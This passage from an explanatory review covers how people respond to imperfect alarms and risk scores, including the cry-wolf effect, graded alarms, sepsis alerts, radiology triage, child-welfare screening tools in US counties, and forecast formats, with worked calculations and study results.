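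Most of these alarms are false because sepsis is rare. If an alarm detects a share *h* of events and sounds falsely in a share *f* of other cases, and events make up a share *b* of all cases, then

positive predictive value = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If the same software were used on a ward where 20% of patients had sepsis, 69% of its alarms would be true. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings, because dangerous conditions are usually rare.

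People find this conversion hard to do in their heads, so it matters which figure they see. In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) had 60 people steer simulated drones while an imperfect detector alerted them to threats in photographs. Some participants were told how often the detector was right when it gave an alert and when it didn't, some were told its overall accuracy, and some were told what share of threats it detected and what share of safe scenes it correctly gave no alert for. The last group relied on the detector less appropriately and scored lower than the others. Overall accuracy can still mislead when events are rare, since software that never sounded an alarm would be right about 98% of the patients in the table.

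### Compliance and reliance on silence

*Compliance* means acting when an alarm sounds, and *reliance on silence* means assuming that all is well when no alarm sounds. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer analyses how a rational user would do each. A false alarm is a reason to doubt later alarms but not later silences, so it should reduce only compliance. Missed events should reduce only reliance on silence, because they are a reason to keep watching during silences but not to doubt the alarms.

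Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students who used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge for faults. A fault occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. Some students had no alarm, and the others had one of three kinds. The experimenters told students with an imperfect alarm which type of error to expect.

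| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Missed faults | Seconds to respond after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, misses didn't slow people's responses to the alarm. False alarms, however, damaged both behaviours. Students with many false alarms tracked the target worse than students with a perfect alarm before any alarm had sounded, which suggests they were watching the gauge although their alarm never missed a fault. They were also worse at detecting faults than students with no alarm.

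Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms lower trust in the whole system because they are more noticeable than misses. They also suggest that students may have looked at the gauge early to judge the next alarm faster. That would be sensible when 44% of alarms are false, but the students' slow responses suggest it didn't work.

A later experiment casts doubt on the first explanation. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), gave 60 students a red or green light before each image they inspected, and told them afterward whether they had judged the image correctly. This made the two kinds of error about equally noticeable. The accuracy of the green lights didn't affect compliance with the red ones. But when only 75% of red lights were right, rather than 95%, the green lights no longer influenced students, although 90% of green lights were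 right in both groups. People may fear misses so much that any sign of unreliability makes them look for themselves. All the groups would have done better by following the lights.

These experiments changed one type of error while holding the other steady, but a designer who moves an alert's threshold changes both, in opposite directions. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a steering task while an alert helped them spot collision risks. One group's alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses in 80 encounters, and another's made 16 false alarms and 4 misses. The second group steered better and detected risks more accurately. About 70% of that group's alerts were true, and the researchers warn against assuming the same benefit when most alerts are false. The benefit also isn't reliable, because in four experiments in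 Colcombe's dissertation, people did worse on their other task when the alert gave more false alarms.

### The cry-wolf effect

When many alarms are false, people respond slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the *cry-wolf effect*. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments on this effect with 256 students. Participants did arithmetic to order chemicals for a simulated plant and decided whether to rework containers that an alarm had flagged as faulty. In every condition, the alarm flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of sound ones. The researchers varied how many containers were faulty so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true. Everyone practised with feedback and then saw the exact figures.

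In the first experiment, students couldn't check whether an alarm was true. Of the 35 students in the three groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored at least 90% of all alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all. In the two groups with more accurate alarms, 16 of 21 students responded to nearly all.

Ignoring the alarms was often the right choice. If a missed event costs *M* and a needless response costs *F*, it pays to respond when the share of true alarms, *p*, satisfies

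*p* > *F* / (*M* + *F*)

The experiment penalised both mistakes equally, so the break-even point was 50%. When 30% of alarms were true, a student who ignored them all would be right about 70% of the time. A student who responded to a random 30% of them would be right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Some people do something like this, which researchers call *probability matching*. In the 30% group, the students who used a mixed strategy responded to 47% of alarms on average.

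On a hospital ward, missing a real case does far more harm than responding to a false alarm. If missing a case of sepsis did 20 times as much harm as examining a patient needlessly, staff should respond whenever more than about 5% of alarms are true. Ignoring alarms that are true 16% of the time would then be under-reliance, even though each one is probably false.

#### When people can check

In the second experiment, students could check the data behind an alarm, which took about eight seconds away from the arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, students checked most of them, and no student ignored nearly all of them. Students in that group made the right decision on 98% of alarms. In the group where 90% of alarms were true, students often responded without checking, so they made the right decision on only 87%.

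This checking took time from the other task. In the three groups with the least accurate alarms, students completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Nearly doubling the time a check took made little difference, but adding a third task did. Three of the 12 students with the least accurate alarms then ignored more than 90% of their alarms.

Students were also more willing to risk a needless response than a miss. They checked alarms more often when 30% were true than when 70% were, at least when they had the third task, even though guessing was equally risky and the penalties were the same. The chemical plant story may have made misses seem worse.

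Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms made participants rely less on the absence of an alarm. But in the groups with the most false alarms, the absence of an alarm was also the most reliable, because so few containers were faulty. This could have hidden any such effect.

### Warnings beside the data

People can also respond too much to a useless warning. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) had students judge visual signals in a simulated production task with the help of a warning indicator. He varied how informative the warning was and how close it was to the signal. Students partly adjusted to the quality of the warning, but they kept responding to uninformative warnings throughout the experiment. These warnings were particularly hard to ignore when the display integrated them with the signals being judged.

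Placing a warning near the relevant data normally helps because people can compare the two without searching. If a patient's blood pressure reading turns red, for example, a nurse can immediately see what the alarm is about. But the nurse can't read the number without seeing the warning. If the warning is often wrong, a separate light might be easier to disregard, though harder to interpret when the warning is right.

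Meyer's result and the cry-wolf effect can both come from people adjusting imperfectly to how useful a warning is, though the two seem to conflict. Someone who responds to a useless warning a third of the time has reduced their compliance but still complies too much, while responding to a third of a hospital's sepsis alarms may be too little.

### Graded alarms

An alarm with one threshold gives the same signal for a borderline case as for an almost certain one. A *graded alarm*, also called a likelihood alarm, uses several thresholds to show how likely an event is, for example with yellow for possible and red for probable.

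Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alarms in 1988 with people who did a tracking task while monitoring a display of four numbers. They concluded that graded alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load. In *Enhancing decision making by implementing likelihood alarm technology in integrated displays*, Clark and Bustamante (2008) found that graded alarms made 40 students more accurate in a simulated flight, especially when engine faults were rare.

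Another chemical-plant experiment, *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014) by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, tested how people use graded alerts. Each of 44 students used one of three alarm systems, which all flagged the same 68 of 100 containers. Thirty of the 100 were faulty, and the students couldn't check the alerts.

| | Single alarm | Yellow and red | Yellow, amber and red |
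|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to red | 38 of 68 (43% true) | 16 of 16 (88% true) | 16 of 16 (88% true) |
| Responses to amber | | | 12 of 18 (50% true) |
| Responses to yellow | | 12 of 52 (29% true) | 1 of 34 (18% true) |
| Estimated faulty containers repaired | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Estimated needless repairs | 22 | 10 | 9 |

The estimates in the last two rows assume that students couldn't tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour. The total number of responses didn't differ significantly between the systems, but with graded alarms, students directed more of them at real faults and made significantly fewer needless repairs. The number of missed faults didn't differ significantly.

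Students with three colours treated yellow almost like silence, so they in effect had an alarm with a higher threshold. *Do We Really Need More Stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2020) therefore repeated the comparison with a fourth system, a single alarm that sounded only for cases that would have been amber or red. By design, it missed about seven of the 30 faults. Yet people using it missed fewer faults than people using any other system, because they obeyed every alarm. The ordinary single alarm flagged nearly all the faults, but its users ignored many of its alarms.

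This result favours a higher threshold over extra colours, but it depends on conditions that may not hold in a hospital. The experiment penalised a missed fault and a needless repair equally. Participants also had no information except the alarm, whereas a nurse can examine the patient. With a very high threshold, some patients would never trigger an alarm, while a yellow warning would give staff a chance to check on them.

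In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), Wiczorek and Manzey compared graded and single alarms, with and without the option to check the alerts. People did better on both tasks with graded alarms, and best when they could also check. Checking improved their decisions about alerts with either system, but it made them worse at the other task only with the single alarm. The graded alarms' colours probably helped them decide which alerts were worth checking.

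Graded alerts didn't help the student pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's study, and in some conditions made their steering worse or their responses slower. The pilots could see the other aircraft on a map and had to judge each risk themselves. The middle grade covered only the cases closest to the boundary between safe and unsafe, so it may have given pilots something else to interpret at the hardest moments. Graded alerts seem most useful when a single-level alert would usually be false, the user is busy, and each colour requires a clearly different response.

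*Accurate prediction of sepsis from pediatric emergency department to PICU* describes a system for children that gives low, medium and high sepsis alerts, each with its own response protocol. The researchers validated it on past records, which can't show whether staff would follow the protocols.

### Alerts in hospitals and security centres

The share of alerts that are true is often much lower in practice than in experiments. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on cybersecurity alerts, cites measurements from one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. At that rate, an analyst who checked one alert a minute would find a real attack about once every four working weeks.

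Hospitals have had mixed results with sepsis alerts. A 2021 outside evaluation of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model covered 38,455 hospital stays. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. It also raised alerts in 17% of stays without sepsis. These figures imply alerts in about 7,000 stays, of which only about 800 involved sepsis. Changing the alert threshold could not have fixed both problems, because catching more cases would have meant more false alarms.

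Another system, TREWS, did better in a 2022 study of five hospitals. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the study covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. Among patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for differences between patients. But staff chose which alerts to confirm quickly, and they may have been faster with patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise and treat.

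*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under standard care. To judge the alert fully, a hospital would also need to know how many patients without sepsis received antibiotics because of it. Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies that linked emergency-department sepsis alerts to 19% lower mortality, and argues that hospitals should also track overtreatment and the burden of alerts on staff.

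All 14 participants in *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, a field study in a heart and lung intensive care unit, talked about that burden. One estimated that 85% of alarms were false but felt ethically obliged to check every one, much as Manzey's students checked alarms that were nearly always false. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty found mainly negative effects, and in some cases staff ignored the alarms or switched them off.

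The number of alerts, as well as their accuracy, seems to matter. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 computer alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than nurses who received fewer than 10. Both measures were self-reported, and the nurses with more alerts may also have had busier shifts.

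One way to limit the burden is to agree on an *alert budget*, the number of alerts staff will accept each day, before choosing a threshold. *From Sentiment to Signal* gives the example of a 20-bed intensive care unit where software scores each patient six times a day. If 5% of the 120 daily scores trigger an alert and 20% of alerts are useful, staff get six alerts a day, about five of them useless. With a budget of two alerts a day, at most 1.7% of scores can trigger one.

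A limit on alarms also determines which problems go unflagged. In *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms*, researchers simulated alarms for nine symptoms that might worsen after cancer treatment. When each symptom could trigger an alarm before 10% of treatments, 28.5% of nausea alarms were true, but they caught only 34.5% of the cases in which nausea got worse. Together, the nine alarms would have flagged more than a third of treatments. The researchers then limited alarms to 10% of treatments overall, using the same risk threshold for every symptom. Most types of alarm became more accurate, but none would have sounded for nausea or anxiety.

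## How risk scores shape what comes first

Staff who don't have time for every case often work from a risk score, a coloured icon or an ordered list rather than a single alarm. All three are derived from a predicted probability and convey less information than it does.

Much of the field evidence comes from child protection agencies in the United States, which can't visit every family reported for abuse or neglect. Some agencies give their staff a score from 1 to 20 for each child, based on a model's estimate of the chance that the child will enter foster care within two years. The model bases this estimate largely on the family's past contact with public services. Staff weigh the score and the new report when deciding whether to send an investigator.

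### From a probability to a place in the queue

To set the scores, the developers rank children by predicted risk and divide them into 20 groups of about equal size, so a child with a score of 15 has a higher predicted risk than about 70% of the others. But a one-point difference in score can mean a much larger difference in risk at some points on the scale than at others. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, describe the tool in Douglas County, Colorado, where the eight lowest scores on the dial all meant less than a 5% chance of foster care, while a score of 20 meant 35%.

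A similar tool in another Colorado county had even more uneven steps between scores. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, put the chance of foster care at under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for 15 and 48% for 20. Each one-point increase in the score added about 1 percentage point on average up to 15, and about 7 after that. The table shows three invented families on that county's scale.

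| | Family A | Family B | Family C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of foster care | 0.4% | 14% | 48% |
| Score | 1 | 15 | 20 |
| Risk band (cut at 13 and 18) | Low | Medium | High |
| Place in the queue | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

The gap in risk between B and C is two and a half times the gap between A and B. On the score scale it looks much smaller, because B and C are five steps apart while A and B are fourteen apart. In the risk bands and the queue, the two gaps look the same. The bands also put an 18 and a 20 in the same category, but a 17 and an 18 in different ones. The queue doesn't show even the general level of risk, since Family C would still be first if its risk were 5% and everyone else's were lower.

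Some information is lost before any of these steps because the display emphasises the highest score in a household. It does this because a report often covers several children, but staff make one decision for the household. If 15% of children scored 18 or more and siblings' scores were unrelated, a household with three children would have a 39% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.85³). Siblings' scores are usually similar, so the real effect is smaller, but large families are still more likely to reach the top band.

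Both Colorado counties displayed the probabilities. Douglas County showed a chart of placement rates next to the dial, and the other county a percentage in the corner of the screen. But staff in both talked only about the score from 1 to 20. One Douglas County caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another found middling scores "useless". Eiermann and colleagues suggest that the score was more prominent, or that the placement rates in the middle of the scale were too similar to seem meaningful.

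A middling score can still be informative, because it doesn't mean a 50% chance. In the second county, even a score of 15 meant only a 14% chance. Whether that justifies a visit depends on how much risk the agency is willing to leave uninvestigated, and the dial doesn't show that level.

### Colours that depend on everyone else

Percentiles can also determine colours. *AI-Based Delirium Risk Prediction Compared With the Validated 4AT-Score Screening Tool* (Franceschini, Valentini and colleagues, 2026) studied a hospital tool that predicts delirium, a sudden state of confusion common in older patients. The tool's developers set the cut-offs so that the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk would get a red icon on the ward list, the next 10% a yellow one and the rest no icon. The researchers then followed 2,002 patients on a trauma ward in Graz, Austria.

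| Icon | Planned share of patients | Share on this ward | Patients with delirium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5% | 14.8% | 106 of 296 (36%) |
| Yellow | 10% | 17.1% | 59 of 342 (17%) |
| None | 85% | 68.1% | 24 of 1,364 (1.8%) |

(The 36% is somewhat inflated. The researchers counted 21 patients as cases only because they had had delirium on an earlier stay, and the tool automatically gives such patients the highest risk score. Without them, the figure is 31%.)

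About a third of the patients on the ward had an icon, twice the planned share. This was probably because the cut-offs came from a broader group of patients, while more than a quarter of those on this ward were over 80. A nurse who had learned that red meant "the top 5%" would have been wrong about this ward, and the icon did not show a probability.

Franceschini and colleagues note that a ward may not have the staff to give preventive care to a third of its patients, and that the hospital could reset the cut-offs. Resetting them to match each ward would keep the workload steady but change what the colours mean. Red might mean a 3% risk on a ward of healthy young patients, while a patient with a 30% risk on a ward for the very old might have no icon. Cut-offs at fixed probabilities would keep the meaning constant but could produce more red icons than the staff can handle.

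### What happens to cases without a flag

Moving some cases forward in a queue delays others. In radiology, for example, software can reorder the list of scans waiting for a radiologist so that suspected emergencies come first. Suppose 20 scans are waiting, each takes six minutes to read, and four show an emergency. The software flags three of those four, along with three scans that show no emergency.

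| Average wait in minutes | In random order | Flagged scans first |
|---|---|---|
| The three flagged emergencies | 57 | 15 |
| The missed emergency | 57 | 75 |
| All 20 scans | 57 | 57 |

The average wait for an emergency falls from 57 minutes to 30. But nobody reads any faster, so the average wait over all 20 scans can't change, and the emergency that the software missed is read later than it would have been without the software.

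The delay grows when new scans keep arriving, because each newly flagged scan goes ahead of the unflagged ones. If scans arrive at random and flagged and unflagged ones take equally long to read, queueing theory gives each group's average wait as a multiple of the wait under first come, first served:

flagged scans: (1 − *u*) / (1 − *f*)

unflagged scans: 1 / (1 − *f*)

Here *u* is the share of the radiologist's time spent on all scans, and *f* is the share spent on flagged scans. With *u* at 90% and *f* at 30%, flagged scans wait one-seventh as long as before, and unflagged scans wait 43% longer. If the software flags twice as many scans, so that *f* is 60%, flagged scans wait a quarter as long as before, and unflagged scans wait two and a half times as long. Flagging too many scans therefore reduces the time saved for flagged scans and makes the others wait much longer. A hospital can limit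 the harm by setting a maximum wait, after which any scan moves to the front.

This delay happens even if the radiologist reads every scan with equal care, so it doesn't depend on over-reliance. A radiologist who takes the missing flag as reassurance may also make an omission error when the scan comes up.

On the trauma ward, 24 of the 189 patients with delirium (13%) had no icon. If staff had reserved preventive care for patients with icons, these 24 would have gone without it, but the study didn't test how staff used the icons. Nurses there also screened patients with a short questionnaire, which can detect delirium once it has begun. This screening matters most for patients without an icon, because the display doesn't distinguish someone with almost no risk from someone just below the yellow cut-off.

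### Why the highest risk isn't always the first priority

Ranking people by risk puts those most likely to come to harm first, but they aren't always the ones who would benefit most from help. Suppose a visit would cut one family's risk of serious harm from 35% to 33%, and another's from 12% to 5%. A hundred visits would prevent two cases of serious harm among families like the first, and seven among families like the second.

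If *r* is the risk without a visit and *e* is the share of that risk that a visit removes, then

benefit = *r* × *e*

For the first family, *e* is about 6%, and for the second it is 58%. Ranking by risk gives the right order when *e* is the same for everyone. The family with a 12% risk should come first only if a visit is more than about 2.9 times (35/12) as effective for it as for the other family.

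Delirium prevention may come close to the simple case. Franceschini and colleagues cite estimates that 30–40% of cases are preventable. If preventive care cut every patient's risk by a third, it would prevent about 12 cases per 100 patients with a red icon, 6 per 100 with a yellow one and fewer than 1 per 100 with none. It would then make sense to treat patients with a red icon first.

In child protection, *e* probably varies much more. A family with a long record may already have a caseworker, so another investigation might add little. Grimon and Mills report that, within the previous year, the agency had investigated 30% of the children with the highest score.

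These tools predict foster care placement, which the authorities decide. An investigator who finds a child in danger may make the child safer by having the child placed in foster care. A fall in placements is therefore a poor measure of whether a visit helped.

Effective preventive care can also make accurate flags look like mistakes. On the trauma ward, 473 patients had an icon but no delirium. Some may never have been likely to develop it, while others may have avoided it because of that care.

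### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced its tool in August 2016. A hotline worker takes the call, looks up the family's records, runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. If the score for foster care is 18 or more, investigation is the default, and the worker needs the supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

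*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined 11,802 reports from before and after the change, all of which staff could choose whether to investigate. Staff investigated about 45% in both periods, probably because the agency investigates as many cases as it has staff for. But among reports with a correctly calculated score in the default range, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

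A fault in the live system had entered zeros for some facts about families, such as counts of past events, so many of the scores shown on screen were too low. Staff didn't know about the fault. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared staff decisions with both the displayed and the corrected versions.

Staff agreed to investigate in 66% of cases when the screen called for an investigation by default, and in 57% when it did so only because of the fault. They adjusted much more when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11–15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15% of the second, which suggests that the hotline staff had judged these families well.

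In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) confirmed the pattern in 14,475 reports by comparing similar reports with the same displayed score. Staff were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when that score was too low, but only about 4 points less likely when it was too high.

These results don't show that staff noticed the errors. Staff had heard the caller and could open the correct records, so they would have investigated more of the families whose scores were too low even if they had ignored the score completely. But the score did have some effect on their decisions, since each extra point displayed raised the chance of an investigation by about 1 percentage point in the same comparison.

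It is also hard to say how many of the 57% were over-reliance errors. The model would not have triggered the default with correct data, but some of those children may have needed an investigation anyway because of something the caller said.

#### How staff used the tool

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed 13 hotline workers and supervisors. They saw staff compare the score with details the model lacked. In one case, a high score seemed to come from a father's record, but the worker knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In others, separated parents had repeatedly reported each other during a dispute, which raised the score even though there was no sign of danger to the child.

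Staff knew little about how the model worked, so they guessed scores before running it and reran it with a relative left out to see what changed. They correctly believed that more past reports raised the score, but they thought having more children did too, although the model gave the number of children a negative weight.

A few staff also said that they sometimes accepted the default score against their own judgement. They knew that an analytics team discussed their override rate at monthly meetings, and they found it tedious to write the required justification for each override.

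#### What the default changed

The default also changes what staff see. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, describes a version in which a "High Risk Protocol" message replaces the number when the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger. A low-risk message replaces it when the score is below 11 and no child is under 12. Staff can override the low-risk message without approval, so closing a high-scoring report is harder than investigating a low-scoring one.

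Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the tool, compared 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving White children. The gap narrowed by about 3 points afterwards, mainly among high-scoring reports. This is consistent with a default, which gives staff the same starting point for every family above the threshold.

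They also found fewer missed cases among high-scoring reports and fewer needless investigations among the others. However, they judged both by whether the child later entered foster care, which partly depends on whether anyone investigated. They compared time periods rather than randomised groups, so other changes in the county could also have contributed.

### Douglas County's team meetings

In Douglas County, a team of caseworkers discusses each report and decides together. The county randomly assigned some teams to see the score and recorded the meetings. Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts covering 207 reports from teams with and without the score. The teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report, and those with the score were told to look at it only after reaching an initial view.

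When the score matched a team's own view, the team welcomed it and moved on. One caseworker said that a low score "sounds about right". The researchers found no case in which a team questioned a score that agreed with its view. Teams paid attention to very high and very low scores and dismissed those in the middle, even though they most needed help with the reports they were unsure about.

When an extreme score contradicted caseworkers' judgment, they usually explained it away. They argued that the model put too much weight on old events or alcohol, or had no information about the present situation. The last point was correct, because the model didn't use the new report. Other explanations were mistaken. For example, some caseworkers attributed high scores to the parents' criminal records, which the model didn't use either.

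The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In one, a team had decided not to investigate a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, they reconsidered whether the child's cuts could have come from scratching. In the other, a team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker contacted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a joint investigation. In both cases, the score prompted staff to look again at evidence they already had.

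Eiermann and colleagues found no significant relationship between the score and the decision. They take this as a sign that the scores rarely changed anyone's mind. It also suggests that the teams were judging something different from what the model predicted, because accurate assessments of the same risk would tend to agree even if the scores didn't influence the teams. With 207 reports, though, the analysis could have missed a modest relationship.

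The meetings were recorded soon after the tool was introduced, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were watching. In the larger trial that included these meetings, teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases, according to Eiermann and colleagues.

### A trial that measured harm to children

Grimon and Mills tested whether children are safer when the teams reviewing reports about them can see risk scores. Their trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. They randomly assigned each household to have its scores either shown to the teams or hidden from them. Teams of about five people heard the report, looked at the score if they had one, and discussed the case until they agreed. They had no rule for what to do with a high score. The teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they had access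 to it.

The researchers then linked the children to hospital records across the state. Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children whose scores the teams could see, a drop of 0.034 from an average of 0.166 admissions per child. The estimate is uncertain (*p* = 0.068). An index that combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children (*p* = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them. The improvement was largest at the high end of the index, with 60% fewer children in the top 1%.

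The teams achieved this without investigating more children or favouring those with high scores. In both groups, about 30% of reports led to an investigation, and reports with higher scores were hardly more likely to be investigated.

The teams chose different children to investigate when they had the scores. Later harm among the children they did not investigate was 0.06 standard deviations lower than without the scores, so they had probably left out fewer children in danger. Investigators also found an injury in a larger share of the cases they investigated, an increase of 5 percentage points from a base of 6%.

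#### How a score can help people who don't follow it

Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the teams' notes. When the score was available, teams were more likely to mention the timing of events, using words such as "new" or "prior" (up 4.3 percentage points), and the family's structure, such as siblings and custody (up 4.1 points, *p* = 0.059). Almost all the benefits were in complex cases, such as those where the team expressed uncertainty in its notes or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

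The researchers propose that the score summarised a long and disorganised history, giving teams more time to ask what had changed. A family with a high score but no new danger might not need another visit, while a sudden change in a family with a middling score might justify one. If so, the teams were choosing partly by expected benefit rather than by risk alone. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers couldn't observe how much each child stood to gain. They also can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded teams to consider the family's history.

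The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the agency had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even with assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the children would have fared no better than they did when teams could see the score. The rule would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than staff did on their own.

Making investigation the default for the highest scores would probably have added little, because teams that could see the scores had already found most of the children it would have caught. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams didn't investigate, average harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the norm when scores were hidden, but only 0.1 above it when teams could see them.

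### Comparing the three counties

| | Allegheny County | Douglas County | Grimon and Mills's county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | A score, or a high- or low-risk message | A dial, with a chart of placement rates | A score for each child, with the highest most prominent |
| Default rule | Investigate if the score is 18 or more | None | None |
| Who decides | A hotline worker and a supervisor | A team | A team |
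| When they see the score | After taking the call and entering the details | After reaching an initial view | After hearing the report, before deciding |
| Main result | More investigations of high-scoring reports | Two decisions changed | The same number of investigations, better chosen |

The default seems to have had the most direct effect on which reports came first. It gave staff a specific action and made any other action more work, whereas a dial left them to decide what to do about a score of 12 or 16. The default is an improvement only if the highest scores mark the cases where a visit helps most.

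The two team-based systems displayed similar scores but seem to have had very different effects. Timing may be one reason, since Douglas County teams already had a decision to defend when they saw the score, while the other teams could use it to guide their discussion. But the trial in the second county was much larger and measured children's health, and its effect on individual decisions was subtle, so 207 transcripts from that county might also have shown few cases in which the score changed a team's decision. No study has varied the timing, the display and the default separately.

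### Why these professionals resisted wrong scores

Allegheny staff and laboratory participants differed less than it first appears. Skitka's students followed 65% of their aid's wrong directions, and Allegheny staff followed 57% of the wrong defaults. But staff investigated about 45% of all reports anyway, so the wrong defaults probably caused far fewer than 57 needless investigations per 100. Staff strongly resisted displayed scores that were too low.

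De-Arteaga and colleagues think the main reason is that staff had other information. The fault corrupted the score but not the records behind it, and staff also had evidence from the call that the model never used. A radiologist looking at the same image as the AI has no such independent source. Staff also had more time, since a call and its report took around half an hour, while Skitka's students had to check their aid and steer at the same time.

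De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggest that experience of working without the tool may have helped. If so, resistance would fade as new staff replaced workers with that experience. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by comparing 11 workers who had substantial experience from before the tool with 16 who had started after it. The newer workers followed the score slightly more closely: each point raised the chance of an investigation by 1.1 percentage points for them and 0.8 for the experienced workers. But the newer workers were just as good at compensating for scores that were too low, which suggests that access to the records mattered more than having worked without a score.

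The tool didn't explain its scores. If the screen had listed the facts behind each score, staff might have spotted the false zeros, but they might also have accepted the list as a summary and stopped opening the records.

Staff also had good reason to think the score didn't address their question, since it predicted foster care over two years and they were trying to decide whether a child was safe now. That made the score easy to set aside, whether or not it was correct. Some of what looks like resistance to wrong scores may therefore be general under-reliance, which would also lead people to reject correct scores.

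Staff also resisted the scores mostly in one direction. They often investigated despite a score that was too low, but outside the top band they investigated reports with scores that were too high about as often as those with correct scores. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff would rather investigate needlessly than miss a child in danger. This preference protects children when the score is falsely low, but only if something else in the case worries the person deciding. Douglas County's teams never questioned a score that matched their own view, so they probably would not have challenged a falsely low score if they had mistakenly decided to close the case.

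## How the form of a forecast changes decisions

A forecaster can present the same prediction as a single number, a range, a probability or a set of possible outcomes. People may act differently depending on the form, because each tends to lead to a different mistake. The table shows an invented forecast for a bus that will most likely arrive in 10 minutes, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes.

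| Form | What the rider sees | A likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | 10 minutes | The bus will arrive in exactly 10 minutes |
| Range | 6–14 minutes | The bus can't arrive before 6 minutes |
| Probability | 84% chance of arriving after 7 minutes | A rider who turns up at 7 minutes is sure to catch it |
| Set of outcomes | 20 dots, three of them before 7 minutes | The bus will arrive at one of the times with a dot |

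Many riders know not to take the single number literally. But Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026) point out in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* that readers who see no measure of uncertainty make their own guesses, which vary widely.

### Vote share and the chance of winning

Suppose a forecaster expects a candidate in a two-way race to get *s*% of the vote, and the forecast's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ percentage points. The candidate needs more than 50%, so

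chance of winning = Φ((*s* − 50) / σ)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its centre. If *s* is 52 and σ is 2, the candidate is one standard deviation above 50, and the chance of winning is Φ(1), or 84%.

| Expected vote share | Chance of winning if σ = 2 | Chance of winning if σ = 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 69% | 59% |
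| 52% | 84% | 68% |
| 55% | 99% | 87% |

A lead that looks small as a vote share can look overwhelming as a chance of winning. Readers can't convert one into the other without knowing the forecast's uncertainty (σ), and few could do the calculation even if they knew it.

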